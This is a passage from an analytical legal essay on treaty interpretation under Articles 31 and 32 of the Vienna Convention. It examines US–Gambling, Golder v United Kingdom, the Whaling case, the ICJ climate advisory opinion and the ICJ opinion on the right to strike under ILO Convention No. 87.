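The panel treated both papers as context under Article 31(2), meaning agreements or accepted instruments connected with the treaty. Secretariat staff had drafted the papers, but the panel regarded the negotiators as their "intellectual" authors because they had asked for the papers, discussed them in formal and informal meetings where they could request changes, and agreed to their circulation. The panel concluded that the members had agreed on the papers as aids to interpreting the finished schedules as well as to negotiating them. The panel's chairman, B. K. Zutshi, was India's ambassador to the GATT from 1989 to 1994 and may have had his own view of how delegations had used the papers. Third World Network, a campaign group for developing countries, describes him as one of those countries' most important negotiators.

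The Appellate Body accepted that a paper written by staff could be context if there was sufficient evidence that the parties had agreed on it, or accepted it, as something related to the treaty. Asking for a paper and using it to prepare offers is not enough. At most, this shows that the parties agreed to use the paper while negotiating. The panel had cited no direct evidence that they also agreed to use it when interpreting the result.

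There was also evidence against such an agreement. The Guidelines contain a warning that their advice "should not be considered as an authoritative legal interpretation of the GATS". The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which conducted the American defence, had quoted this warning to the panel in its *Answers of the United States to the Panel's Questions* (2004). When the negotiators discussed a draft of W/120 in 1991, the American representative insisted that the list's composition was not a matter for negotiation. The United States, Poland, Malaysia and Austria wanted the list to be illustrative and not to bind anyone to particular terms.

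The warning in the Guidelines is stronger evidence than the minutes of the 1991 discussion, which took place before the Secretariat had finished W/120. The minutes also record an agreement to base the classification on the CPC as far as possible. Still, they fit the Appellate Body's distinction fairly well, since these delegations wanted a common list without a legal duty to follow it.

Later in 2005 the Appellate Body did accept a classification as context, in a dispute over European tariffs on chicken. That classification was the Harmonized System, which covers goods and is itself a treaty, whereas no government had ever signed W/120. *Scheduling in WTO* (2006), a post on a trade law blog, welcomed the change but warned that it would help only with goods, and only down to the sixth digit of the code, below which each country makes its own categories.

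### The route through Article 32

After setting aside the two papers, the Appellate Body applied the rest of Article 31. The American schedule refers to W/120 twice to define part of a subsector, which suggested that the United States sometimes used the list to define its commitments. Other members' schedules counted as context because all schedules are part of the GATS. Eight of them, including those of Austria, Sweden and the European Communities, named gambling, apparently to exclude it. Five others, including those of Japan and Australia, contained CPC codes that kept gambling out of "sporting services". The United States could not identify a schedule in which sporting services clearly included gambling. But each schedule has its own logic, and the Appellate Body did not think that the others settled the meaning of this one. The GATS aims for clear and predictable commitments, but that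 purpose did not show what this commitment covered.

Antigua also relied on later practice, including a 2001 version of the Guidelines. A WTO council had adopted this version for future negotiations and declared it non-binding, so it was poor evidence of what members thought their existing commitments meant.

The Appellate Body concluded that the entry was still ambiguous, which allowed it to use supplementary means to determine the meaning. It had finished applying one article before turning to the next, the method Mortenson criticises. Mortenson also disputes Georges Abi-Saab's description of the rules as a sequence of steps. Abi-Saab was one of the three members who heard the appeal.

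Nobody disputed that the two papers qualified under Article 32, and the United States itself had called them "mere 'preparatory work'". The Appellate Body therefore read them together with the schedule. It reasoned that negotiators who saw a section so close to W/120 would have expected it to cover the same services unless something clearly indicated otherwise, and that omitting the codes did not. Two American drafts from late 1993 had included a cover note stating that the commitments corresponded to W/120 except where specifically noted. The note was missing from the final version, and the European Communities explained that such notes had disappeared during technical checks. The entry had not changed, so other delegations had no reason to think its scope had. The Appellate Body upheld, for different reasons, the panel's finding that the United States had made a commitment on gambling.

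### Why the status of the papers mattered

Both routes led to the same result because the papers contained the same codes whichever article they came under. The results could have differed if "sporting" had plainly included gambling. If the papers were context, the adjudicators would have considered them from the start under the general rule, and the papers could have helped to show that the apparent meaning was wrong. As supplementary means, they could have confirmed the clear meaning, but could have justified a different one only if the clear meaning led to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

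The United States therefore argued that the text was clear, which would make the papers irrelevant. In an oral statement to the panel, USTR accused Antigua of trying to turn the rules of treaty interpretation "on their head" by using preparatory work. So the finding of ambiguity decided the appeal. On Mortenson's reading of Article 32, the American position would have been even weaker, because an adjudicator who opened W/120 merely to confirm that "sporting" includes gambling would have found the opposite, and would then have had to consider whether the text was as clear as it had seemed.

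### Whose intention counts

The United States maintained throughout that it had never intended to open this market. The Appellate Body did not investigate whether this was true. Each schedule binds one state, but it is also an integral part of a treaty among all the members, so the interpreter looks for their common intention, as in any other part of the treaty. An American official's private understanding of "sporting" matters only if the other negotiators shared it or had reason to know of it.

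Antigua lost an argument for the same reason. In 1997 the United States International Trade Commission, the agency that maintained the American schedule, published a guide in which subsector 10.D corresponds to CPC group 964. Antigua relied on this apparent admission as subsequent practice, but it was the practice of one state, and the Appellate Body required a common and consistent pattern that implied agreement among the members. The Appellate Body did not decide whether the guide was relevant in any other way.

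The objection to the ruling is that it binds a state to something it never chose. USTR's *Appellant Submission of the United States* (2005) gives the history behind this objection. Americans had restricted gambling since colonial times, Congress had legislated against dubious postal lotteries as early as 1827, and the Wire Act had covered betting by wire since 1961. The United States could find no record of anyone asking it to change these laws in the Uruguay Round, and Antigua had not produced one. Antigua had only suggested that the Americans offered commitments wherever they saw no immediate competitive threat, to encourage other countries to do the same. *WTO Turns Up Heat on US Online Gambling Ban*, a news report on the panel ruling, quotes the American complaint that Antigua wanted a result "never imagined, much less bargained for". Even Pauwelyn, who thought the United States could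 easily make its ban comply with the ruling, believed the panel had implicitly agreed that the United States never meant to commit itself.

One reply is that the United States chose the words, and other governments had only those words to go on because they could not see what American officials had in mind. If a state could reduce a commitment by later explaining what it had privately meant, each state would decide for itself what it had committed to, and the concessions others had made in return would lose much of their value. The mistake would not have been hard to avoid, since eight other schedules excluded gambling by name. The chairman of the services negotiations had also planned consultations for November 1993 on how governments were drafting their schedules. USTR's *U.S. Answers to 2nd Set of Panel Questions* (2004) quotes his request that delegations report common errors in advance.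 Public Citizen, an American consumer group that opposed the ruling, also blamed American negotiators for not being precise about what they had committed.

This answers the claim about private intention, but the United States also made a better argument. Its gambling laws were public, and it argued that nobody could reasonably have expected it to reverse them without negotiation. This concerns what the other parties understood, which is what the Appellate Body was looking for. Article 32 also allows an interpreter to consider the circumstances in which the parties concluded a treaty, and a long-standing public ban is arguably one of them. The Appellate Body did not address this argument in its reasoning on the schedule. The best reply is that a schedule has a column for the limits a state wants to keep, and the United States wrote "None" there. A foreign negotiator who knew about the Wire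 Act could have taken this as an offer to give up the ban for foreign suppliers, or supposed that the Americans had overlooked it.

Probably few negotiators in 1993 thought about online betting. If so, the "common intention" in this case was the meaning that a reasonable negotiator with W/120 at hand would have taken from the schedule, not a thought that the members actually shared. I think that is still the right standard, since no adjudicator could discover what every delegation believed, but it makes the word "intention" rather misleading.

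### Ways out of an unintended promise

The Appellate Body also held that the American ban breached the commitment. Irwin and Weiler (2008), in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, think the decision matters mostly for its treatment of the GATS rules on market access. The United States nearly succeeded in defending the ban under the exception for measures that protect public morals. The Appellate Body accepted that the American laws were necessary for this purpose, as American lawyers stressed in a later USTR submission. The defence failed only because the United States had not shown that the ban applied equally to American companies that took remote bets on horse races.

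In theory, the members could have corrected the result by jointly adopting an authoritative interpretation of the GATS. They have not adopted one for any WTO agreement in thirty years, according to *Arrested Norm Development*, an article on relations between the members and the WTO's adjudicators.

As Pauwelyn had pointed out in 2004, the United States could also withdraw the commitment under Article XXI of the GATS if it offered compensation or accepted retaliation. In early May 2007 it announced that it would withdraw the commitment, which a Los Angeles Times editorial that month, *Gaming a system*, called a "legalistic move". WTO members adopted the report of a compliance panel after the announcement, on 22 May, according to USTR's page on the history of the case, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*. Withdrawal didn't require the United States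 to prove what it had meant in 1993, but it gave other members a claim to compensation for the access they were losing.

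## A right the text does not mention: Golder v United Kingdom

In *Case of Golder v. the United Kingdom* (1975), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether a treaty contained a right that none of its articles names, rather than what a phrase covered, as in the gambling dispute. It held by nine votes to three that the treaty did contain the right. Two of the dissenters had worked on the rules of interpretation and thought that the majority had misapplied them. Gerald Fitzmaurice had been the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on treaties immediately before Waldock, and had taken over Waldock's seat on the Court in 1974. Alfred Verdross had sat on the Commission when it debated the draft rules.

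### A prisoner asks for a lawyer

In October 1969 a disturbance broke out at Parkhurst Prison, on the Isle of Wight, where Sidney Golder was serving fifteen years for robbery with violence. An injured prison officer, Laird, thought Golder was one of the men who had attacked him, and the prison segregated Golder for almost two weeks. Laird then said he was not certain, and another officer reported that, to the best of his knowledge, Golder had taken no part. The authorities drew up disciplinary charges but did not pursue them.

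The entries stayed in Golder's file, and he suspected that Laird's accusation had kept him from getting parole. In March 1970 he asked the Home Secretary for permission to consult a solicitor about suing Laird for libel, since the prison rules did not let him contact a lawyer on such business without it. The Home Office refused. Golder left prison on parole in 1972 and never sued.

Golder's complaint relied on the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6(1) gives everyone, "in the determination of his civil rights and obligations", the right to a fair hearing, held in public and without undue delay, before an impartial and independent "tribunal established by law". The United Kingdom argued that this regulates court proceedings once they have begun but doesn't give anyone a right to start them.

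Golder would have won even without the Article 6 ruling, because all twelve judges found that the refusal breached Article 8, which protects correspondence. The Court awarded no compensation under either article, so the dispute over Article 6 mattered mainly because it concerned what every other state party had promised.

### How the majority found the right

The Vienna Convention would not enter into force for another five years, but the judges used Articles 31 to 33 as a statement of principles that states already accepted. The United Kingdom and the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined complaints before they reached the Court, agreed. The judges also adopted the International Law Commission's description of Article 31 as a single combined operation, which allowed them to base their conclusion on several elements.

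The judges found the clearest support in the French text. It refers to "contestations", or disputes, and a dispute about someone's rights usually exists before anyone takes it to court. It also entitles a person to have "sa cause" heard by a tribunal. The United Kingdom pointed out that "cause" can mean a case already being argued. The judges accepted this, but another dictionary gave a wider sense, the whole set of interests that a person wants to defend. They thought the English phrase could mean "wherever his civil rights and obligations are being determined", which would also cover a claim that had not yet reached a court.

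These readings are possible, but they only allow for a right of access and do not establish one. Words such as "hearing", "judgment" and "trial" fit the British reading better. The majority answered that a guarantee for existing proceedings does not exclude a right to begin them, which is true but proves little. The third dissenter, Judge Zekia, would have reconciled the two language versions the other way, adopting the narrower meaning if one text could have no other. The majority in the Young Loan arbitration later took much the same approach to "Abwertung".

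The United Kingdom also relied on context. Articles 5(4) and 13 of the human rights treaty expressly let people challenge their detention and obtain a remedy for violations of the treaty. The United Kingdom argued that the drafters knew how to provide for access when they wanted to, and that a general right in Article 6 would make these clauses superfluous. The judges replied that the clauses differ in scope from a general right of access to a court. Article 13, for example, requires a remedy before a "national authority", which need not be a court, and only for rights in the treaty itself.

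The judges then turned to the preamble, in which the governments refer to their common heritage of "freedom and the rule of law". The United Kingdom pointed out that, in the same sentence, the governments undertake to enforce only "certain of the Rights" in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The judges accepted that the treaty was selective, and that the preamble mentions the rule of law as part of the states' shared heritage, not as part of the treaty's object and purpose. But belief in the rule of law was one reason why the governments had made the treaty, so the judges thought that good faith required an interpreter to bear it in mind. All the parties also belonged to the Council of Europe, whose Statute obliges its members to accept the rule of law. In civil matters, the judges wrote, "one can scarcely conceive of the rule of law" without access to the courts.

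The Court also relied on systemic integration, the requirement that an interpreter take into account other relevant rules of international law. It counted among those rules the general principles that a person must be able to submit a civil claim to a judge and that states must not deny justice.

The judges' most forceful argument was that if Article 6 covered only proceedings already under way, a state could abolish its courts, or transfer some kinds of claim to officials under its control, without breaching the article. They found it "inconceivable" that the drafters had described the guarantees of a fair trial in detail without first protecting access to a court.

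The Court therefore concluded that access is inherent in Article 6(1). It denied that this extended the states' obligations, and saw no need to consult the preparatory work. It also held that the right is not absolute, since states must be able to regulate it, as they do for children. But the Home Secretary was not entitled to judge whether Golder's claim would succeed, because that was a task for an independent court.

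### Fitzmaurice on consent and silence

Fitzmaurice agreed that access to the courts could reasonably be regarded as an important human right, but he denied that the states had promised it. A national court may have good reason to read its statutes generously, because a legislature can impose rules without the agreement of those they bind. But a treaty binds states only because they consented to it, so an interpreter needs a positive basis for any obligation, either in the words or in an inference that the words make necessary.

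Fitzmaurice thought an inference was necessary only if the provision could not work without it. In his view, Article 6 can work without a right of access, because it requires any trial that takes place to be fair. He compared the majority's argument to a philosophers' example about the King of France. Elaborate safeguards for the King's well-being would be pointless without a King, but that would not prove that he exists. In the same way, safeguards for a trial do not prove that anyone has a right to one.

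He also thought this treaty called for particular caution. It let individuals bring their own governments before an international body, which would have been unthinkable thirty years earlier. Several governments had accepted that procedure only for fixed periods, which they could decline to renew. He concluded that any serious doubt should be resolved in the government's favour, and that the states could amend the treaty if it had a gap.

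Fitzmaurice and Verdross also relied on Article 1, which obliges states to secure the rights "defined" in the treaty. Article 6 does not name a right of access to the courts, let alone define one. Such a right needs a definition, since every country has rules on time limits, fees, and who may sue. Zekia noted that the drafters had usually listed the permitted restrictions next to the right they restricted. The majority recognised the right, subject to limits, but declined to set out a general theory of those limits for prisoners. Fitzmaurice objected that governments would then never know in advance what their obligations were.

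The silence might also have been deliberate. The Bogotá Declaration, which 21 Latin American delegations had adopted, provided that every person may resort to the courts to ensure respect for legal rights. When the drafters of the Universal Declaration borrowed from it, they narrowed this to a remedy for violations of fundamental rights. An early draft of Article 6 contained words that could have provided for access to the courts, but the final text omitted them. Fitzmaurice thought there could be no better evidence of an intention to leave something out than "first including, and then dropping it". Zekia added that European states granted access to courts expressly when they wanted to, as in a separate treaty on the treatment of each other's nationals.

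Verdross suggested that the drafters omitted access to courts because it was so well established in the countries concerned that they assumed it and saw no need for international supervision. On his view, the treaty presupposes courts and access to them, as it presupposes legislatures, but does not guarantee them.

### When a reader may find an unwritten term

Articles 31 and 32 do not mention implied terms. The barrister Cameron Miles, in *Implied Terms in Treaties* (2025), argues that interpreters may still find them, but only by interpreting the express terms under those articles. Some additions are so obvious that they belong to the express term. For example, the Statute of the International Court lets a state in a case choose a judge if the bench includes none of its nationality, and lawyers read this as "only if". Finding an implied term takes more work, because the interpreter must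 identify a silence and then ask whether the rest of the treaty, its context and its purpose require something to fill it.

The history of the rules supports a strict approach to implied terms. In 1964 Waldock proposed a separate article on the principle of effectiveness, partly to limit the terms that interpreters could imply. The International Law Commission dropped the article. Members thought good faith already covered the point, and several feared a version that would give treaties the greatest possible effect. Under the Commission's commentary, effectiveness can support only what the terms express or "necessarily" imply, which is close to Fitzmaurice's standard.

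Miles sets four conditions. An implied term must:

- derive from the treaty's express terms;
- not contradict an express term;
- be necessary;
- take account of the nature of the treaty.

Two opinions that the International Court gave in 1950, on peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, show the difference between finding an unstated duty in a treaty and revising the treaty. Either side could refer a dispute to a commission made up of one representative of each side and a third member. The Court held that each side had to appoint its representative, although no clause expressly required this, because otherwise the procedure would completely fail. The Court was then asked what would happen if a state still refused. The treaties allowed the Secretary-General of the United Nations to appoint the third member, but the Court held that he could not also appoint the missing representative.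 The treaties dealt with his powers expressly, so adding to them would have been a revision.

A more recent example is Bosnia's case against Serbia, which the International Court decided in 2007. The Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent and punish genocide, but has no clause forbidding them to commit it. The Court found that the Convention implies this prohibition, since it would be paradoxical if a state had to stop others from committing genocide but could commit it through its own officials. The judges then checked the drafting history, which they thought supported their reading.

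### Golder under Miles's conditions

Miles presents *Golder* as a case in which other rules of international law helped to fill a gap in the text, but accepts in a footnote that the Court may have gone too far, since Article 6(1) could work without a right of access. Miles also argued for a strict approach as counsel for Spain in an English case about whether Spain had impliedly given up its immunity.

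The express terms "contestations" and "tribunal established by law" give the right of access some basis in the text, and the majority spent much of its reasoning on them. No express term plainly contradicts the right. Article 1 comes closest, because it refers to the rights "defined in Section I", but the treaty strictly defines few of its rights, and Fitzmaurice had to argue instead that it at least names the others.

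Necessity is a harder question. Fitzmaurice's comparison with the King of France fails here because the people who must look after the King do not decide whether he exists, whereas a state can decide whether a claim reaches its courts. If Article 6 covers only existing proceedings, a government can escape its duty to provide a fair hearing by refusing any hearing. The International Court found an unwritten duty in the peace treaties for a similar reason, since one side could otherwise have defeated the whole procedure by doing nothing. Fitzmaurice called the majority's fears unrealistic, and he was surely right that a state is unlikely to abolish all its courts. But a state is much more likely to block particular claims. Golder needed permission from the minister in charge of the officer he wanted to sue, a conflict of interest that Fitzmaurice himself stressed when he discussed Article 8.

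But this argument supports a narrower right than the one the Court announced, which extends to "any claim" about a person's civil rights and obligations. A rule against closing the courts to claims a state would rather not face would be enough to prevent evasion of Article 6. It is debatable whether such a rule would cover Golder. Fitzmaurice pointed out that Golder would still have been in time to sue after serving his full sentence. The majority answered that his release was still remote in 1970 and that even a temporary obstacle can breach a right. That answer is sensible if the right is already established, but it does not show that Article 6 requires a right to bring any claim.

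The content of the right is also less certain than in the best examples of implied terms. In a dispute between Iran and the United States, a tribunal held that the United States had to end certain lawsuits within a reasonable time, although the agreement set no deadline. The tribunal took the period of six to nine months from a related declaration issued on the same day. The *Golder* majority had no such source for the limits on access and left them to later cases.

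The nature of the treaty can support either side. The majority called it a "lawmaking treaty", which suggests common standards that no party should be able to avoid. Fitzmaurice emphasised how much control over their own affairs the states had given up and how easily they could withhold further consent.

On balance, a basic right of access meets Miles's conditions, but the breadth the Court gave it is open to doubt. The judges would have had a stronger case if they had examined the preparatory work, which, on Mortenson's reading of Article 32, they could have consulted to confirm their conclusion. They would then have had to explain why the reference to access had disappeared from the draft. They might have been able to, since drafters sometimes delete words because they reject an idea and sometimes because they think it goes without saying, and Verdross's own account of the omission fits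 the second explanation.

### What holds a purposive reader back

Drafters tend to leave out what they take for granted, and a party can then exploit the omission. An interpreter who reasons from a rule's purpose can prevent this without waiting for every state to agree on an amendment. This approach had practical effects in *Golder*. In *Silver and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a later case that also involved prisoners refused legal advice, the European Court of Human Rights noted that the United Kingdom had made "substantial changes" after the *Golder* judgment. The Court still relies on the right of access, and legalblog.ie's *Access to Court* lists a 2018 Grand Chamber judgment alongside *Golder* as authority for it.

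An interpreter risks substituting their own certainty for evidence of what the parties agreed. The majority's word "inconceivable" describes what those judges could imagine, and three of their colleagues could imagine the opposite. Fitzmaurice warned that one generous reading would make it difficult to refuse others consistently. New Jurist's *The Right to a Court*, a critical essay, treats the right as a revealing case of the Court's tendency to expand the treaty, though only five of the 79 Article 6 violations found against the United Kingdom concern that right.

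If an interpreter reads into a treaty something the text does not mention, the states can later correct that reading if they all agree on a different meaning, but the interpreter should first stay within the limits the text sets. The addition has to serve a particular clause and go no further than that clause needs. Where the parties have dealt with a matter expressly, as they had with the Secretary-General's powers, there is no gap to fill.

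The *Golder* majority applied this last limit to the United Kingdom's own argument. The government claimed that imprisonment carried unwritten restrictions on the right to correspondence in Article 8. The judges refused to add any because Article 8 forbids all interference except on the grounds it lists. Fitzmaurice had objected strongly to an unwritten right in Article 6, but he thought unwritten limits in Article 8 were possible.

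## Meaning settled after signature: the whaling and climate cases

The governments bound by *Golder* could have responded with a joint statement of what Article 6 meant. Under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention, later interpreters would have had to take that statement into account. But Article 31(3) has no test for whether 150 states agree when a few have objected and most have said nothing. In 2018 the International Law Commission adopted conclusions on this problem, with a commentary. Its special rapporteur was Georg Nolte, a German law professor who has since become a judge of the International Court of Justice.

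### The 2018 conclusions

Only the parties' own conduct in applying a treaty can be subsequent practice. That conduct may come from any branch of government, so statutes and court rulings can be evidence, as can diplomatic notes. Companies, campaign groups and expert committees do not create practice by themselves, though states' reactions to them can. According to Zarbiyev (2023), in *A Quiet Revolution in the Making?*, Nolte first proposed that expert committees' pronouncements "may contribute" to a treaty's interpretation, and the Commission adopted a more cautious formula after governments objected.

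An agreement requires a common understanding that the parties know of and accept, so states that behave alike for different reasons have not reached one. The understanding need not itself be legally binding, and a state's silence can amount to acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. Applying these rules depends on genuine records of what states did, and forged ones could mislead an interpreter who cannot check them.

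Practice that doesn't establish the parties' agreement can still support a reading as a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32, but it has much less weight. The Commission drew this distinction in 1964, when it placed the practice of some parties "on a quite different plane" from practice that shows the understanding of all of them.

The Commission also separated interpreting a treaty from amending it. It presumed that parties who agree on a meaning intend to interpret the treaty, and noted that states have not generally recognised amendment by practice. Its 1966 draft included an article allowing such amendment, but the Vienna Conference deleted it. One reason for caution is that an amendment usually needs parliamentary approval, whereas officials can agree on an interpretation among themselves.

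The boundary of interpretation is not firm. Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council's substantive decisions need the "concurring votes" of its permanent members. In practice, the Council has long adopted such decisions even when a permanent member abstains, and the International Court accepted this in 1971. Because an abstaining state has not voted in favour, this practice is close to the limit of what could be called interpretation.

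### Whaling "for purposes of scientific research"

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling (1946) created the International Whaling Commission, in which the parties meet and adopt resolutions. Article VIII lets a party issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it thinks fit. In 1982 the Commission agreed to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Japan then began to catch whales in the Antarctic under research permits. Its second programme, which started in 2005, set yearly targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued Japan in 2010, arguing that the programme was commercial whaling, not scientific research.

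Part of Australia's case depended on the International Whaling Commission's resolutions. A 1995 resolution recommended that researchers kill whales only in exceptional circumstances, to answer critically important questions that other methods could not. If that resolution recorded the parties' agreement on the treaty's meaning, Article VIII permitted lethal research only as a last resort.

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice accepted that the International Whaling Commission's non-binding recommendations can be relevant to interpretation if members adopt them by consensus or unanimously. But members had adopted many of the resolutions without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's, so those resolutions were neither a subsequent agreement nor practice that established such an agreement.

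Japan had joined the consensus on other documents, including a 1986 resolution and a set of guidelines for reviewing permits. These asked governments to consider whether non-lethal methods could achieve the research objectives. The Court found that the documents required Japan to give due regard to non-lethal alternatives, but did not forbid lethal methods simply because an alternative existed.

Japan still lost, by twelve votes to four. The judges focused on the words "for purposes of" rather than adopting Australia's definition of scientific research. Because a programme could include real science and still kill more whales than the science needed, they asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. This test does not depend on officials' private motives. Japan had roughly doubled its minke target without studying whether non-lethal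 methods could replace some of the catch. It had caught only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks in seven seasons, but kept the same research plan. The Court ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

The Court's treatment of the resolutions gives a veto to the state whose conduct is in question, and environmental campaigners might object to that. Without the veto, however, a majority could impose new duties on a state by voting on what the old ones meant. Fitzmaurice's point in *Golder*, that a treaty binds states because they consented to it, applies with more force here because Japan had openly refused its consent. The judgment also shows that weaker texts can matter. The documents Japan had accepted did not change the meaning of Article VIII, but they gave the judges a reason to ask what Japan had done about non-lethal alternatives.

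### How 1.5°C became the primary goal

Article 2 of the 2015 Paris Agreement sets two temperature limits by referring to "holding" global warming to well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. The United Nations General Assembly later asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. The Court gave its advisory opinion in July 2025. According to the American Society of International Law, it was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's history.

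The parties to the Agreement meet regularly and adopt decisions, which the Court said can have legal effects in two ways. Some decisions are binding because the treaty provides for it, such as those on the information that must accompany a national climate plan. Others may be subsequent agreements under Article 31(3)(a), to the extent that they express "agreement in substance" between the parties about the treaty's meaning. The test for this second group comes from the commentary to the Commission's 2018 conclusions.

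The judges applied this test to two decisions. In Glasgow in 2021 the parties recognised that the effects of climate change would be much lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, and resolved "to pursue efforts" to limit warming to 1.5°C. In 2023 they repeated this and encouraged each other to submit targets aligned with 1.5°C. The Court held that both decisions were subsequent agreements and that 1.5°C was now the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal". It added that this goal fitted the Agreement's requirement to rely on the best available science.

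The finding affected the rest of the opinion because the judges used the goal to interpret other articles. Each party must submit a nationally determined contribution, a plan for reducing its emissions, every five years. Some states had argued that the content of these plans was "self-defined". Under Article 4(3), each plan "will" go further than the last and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition". The Court gave three main reasons for rejecting complete discretion:

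- It read "will" as prescriptive, although the drafters had used "shall" in the neighbouring provisions.
- It considered that the duties to account for the plans openly would be meaningless if a state could put anything in them, which is an argument from the principle of effectiveness.
- It connected the required ambition with the purpose of the Agreement, and so with 1.5°C.

The Court concluded that the plans together must be capable of achieving the 1.5°C goal. Each state must exercise due diligence in preparing its own plan, under a stringent standard that varies with the state's past emissions, development and circumstances.

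The International Court of Justice described achieving the 1.5°C temperature goal as an obligation addressed to all the parties as a whole. It required each state individually to have a suitable plan and make its best efforts to carry it out. A state would not breach the Paris Agreement merely because the world warmed by more than 1.5°C. The statement in the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States' Climate Obligations* that the target is "legally binding" therefore needs qualifying.

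The Court's reasoning on the two decisions is open to criticism. "Pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C was already in the Agreement, so a government could have supported the Glasgow wording without thinking that it changed the relation between the two limits. The Glasgow decision also reaffirmed the original goal, including both limits. The 2023 decision encouraged states to set targets, which is different from agreeing on what a treaty means. The Court took a single sentence to infer an agreement on interpretation from these texts, and did not discuss whether the parties had meant to interpret anything.

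A reasonable reply is that both figures come from the treaty, and the parties had repeatedly chosen to emphasise the lower one without the open opposition that had defeated the whaling resolutions. Giving more weight to one of two agreed figures is a smaller step than introducing a new one. But it is closer to amendment than the judges acknowledged when they wrote that the parties' later decisions were meant to interpret their obligations or give them substance, not to modify them.

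The Court's use of practice elsewhere in the opinion was less controversial, but also proved less. The Court held that duties in the 1992 climate convention were binding because the treaty uses the word "shall", and pointed out that states regularly submit the emissions reports it requires. Regular reporting alone is consistent with either a legal duty or a habit of voluntary cooperation, and the argument rested mainly on the word "shall".

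### Reading a treaty with the rest of the law

The climate opinion also shows how much systemic integration can affect interpretation. Some states argued that the Paris Agreement, as the later and more specific treaty, had displaced older obligations. The Court replied that a later treaty supersedes an earlier one only when states cannot comply with both, and that norms on the same issue should, as far as possible, be read as a single set of compatible obligations.

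The judges therefore read the phrase "highest possible ambition" together with states' duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the environment. They also used the climate treaties to interpret customary duties. A state that fully complies with the treaties in good faith probably meets most of its customary duties, though the Court did not treat this as conclusive. A state outside the treaties may also meet these duties by cooperating in an equivalent way. If it does not cooperate in this way, it has the full burden of showing that its policies comply with customary law.

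The Court relied on a passage from its 1971 opinion on Namibia, under which an interpreter applies a treaty within "the entire legal system prevailing at the time of the interpretation". In the 1960s, the International Law Commission had left open which date's law an interpreter should use. In this area of law at least, the Court now uses the law in force at the time of interpretation.

Customary rules are easier to use because they generally bind every state, whereas some parties to the treaty being interpreted may never have joined a second treaty. The Court had to deal with this problem in its next major opinion on interpretation, which concerned a text that states had negotiated together with non-state participants.

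### Governments, employers and workers: the right to strike

The International Labour Organization (ILO) drafts its conventions in a conference of government, employer and worker representatives, but only states can ratify them. Convention No. 87, of 1948, protects freedom of association. Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* notes that 157 of the ILO's 187 members have ratified it and that it does not contain the word "strike". The ILO's expert committee suggested in 1959 that a ban on strikes might conflict with the Convention, and by 1992 it considered that the Convention protected strike action. Employers' representatives have disputed this reading since 1989. In 2012 the dispute prevented the conference committee that reviews compliance from examining any cases. The ILO's governing body referred the question to the International Court of Justice in November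 2023.

On 21 May 2026, the International Court of Justice held by ten votes to four that ILO Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike (*Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*, 2026). The judges did not define the scope of the right, as UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026) also reported.

Some participants argued that the Court should give special weight to the ILO's drafting records, because they contained the deliberations of governments, employers and workers. They said that the ILO had a practice of doing this, and that the practice was one of the organisation's "relevant rules", which Article 5 of the Vienna Convention preserves. The judges were not persuaded, and gave the records only their ordinary role under Article 32.

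The judges began with the text. The Convention gives workers' organisations the right to organise their "activities" and defines those organisations as bodies for "furthering and defending" workers' interests. A strike is an activity that workers undertake to defend their interests. The judges added that a treaty's silence excludes something only if the text, context and purpose point to exclusion. This resembles the reasoning in *Golder*, though the word "activities" gave them a better textual basis than the *Golder* majority had.

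The Court was as strict about subsequent practice as it had been in the whaling case. A "significant majority" of the parties had accepted that the Convention protects strikes, but some had opposed that view, and the judges held that conflicting positions ruled out an agreement under Article 31(3)(b). The pronouncements of the ILO's supervisory bodies did not in themselves count as practice.

The argument from other treaties is harder to accept. Two United Nations covenants of 1966 deal with freedom of association. The first expressly protects the right to strike, and a committee of experts has read the second as protecting it. Neither covenant binds every party to Convention No. 87. The Court held that a rule in another treaty need not bind every party if it expresses their common understanding, and that a large overlap in membership may indicate such an understanding. Only eight parties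 to the Convention were outside the first covenant and seven outside the second. Four were outside both, and the Court looked at each of them. The Comoros, Cuba and Kiribati had given the ILO's supervisory bodies answers compatible with the right, and Saint Lucia had never objected. The Court concluded that the covenants helped to establish a common understanding that the Convention protects strikes.

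But the Court had just found that the parties disagreed about this. Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland opposed the right during the proceedings. The judges answered that none of them had made a reservation to the first covenant that excluded the right to strike as such. This shows that the four accepted a right to strike under the covenant, not that they found the same right in the older Convention No. 87. The covenant even lists the right to strike separately from the right to form unions, which could suggest that its drafters thought the second did not include the first. Both covenants are still relevant, because they refer to Convention No. 87 by name and preserve its guarantees. The Court could have used them as background without attributing a common understanding to states that denied having one.

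Under Article 32, the judges turned to the drafting records. In 1948 the ILO's secretariat had agreed with several governments that the planned convention dealt only with freedom of association, and had left strikes to a separate item on the conference agenda. The Court called the records inconclusive, mainly because the governments had been answering a question about public officials and very few of them had mentioned strikes in general. The Court described the governments' answers fairly, but the secretariat's remark was broader than the question and would have helped the participants who wanted the records to carry more weight.

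The Court then considered the majority's practice, which had not established an agreement, as a supplementary means of interpretation, and found that it confirmed the result. Regional human rights treaties and the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, to which the Court gave "great weight", also confirmed it.

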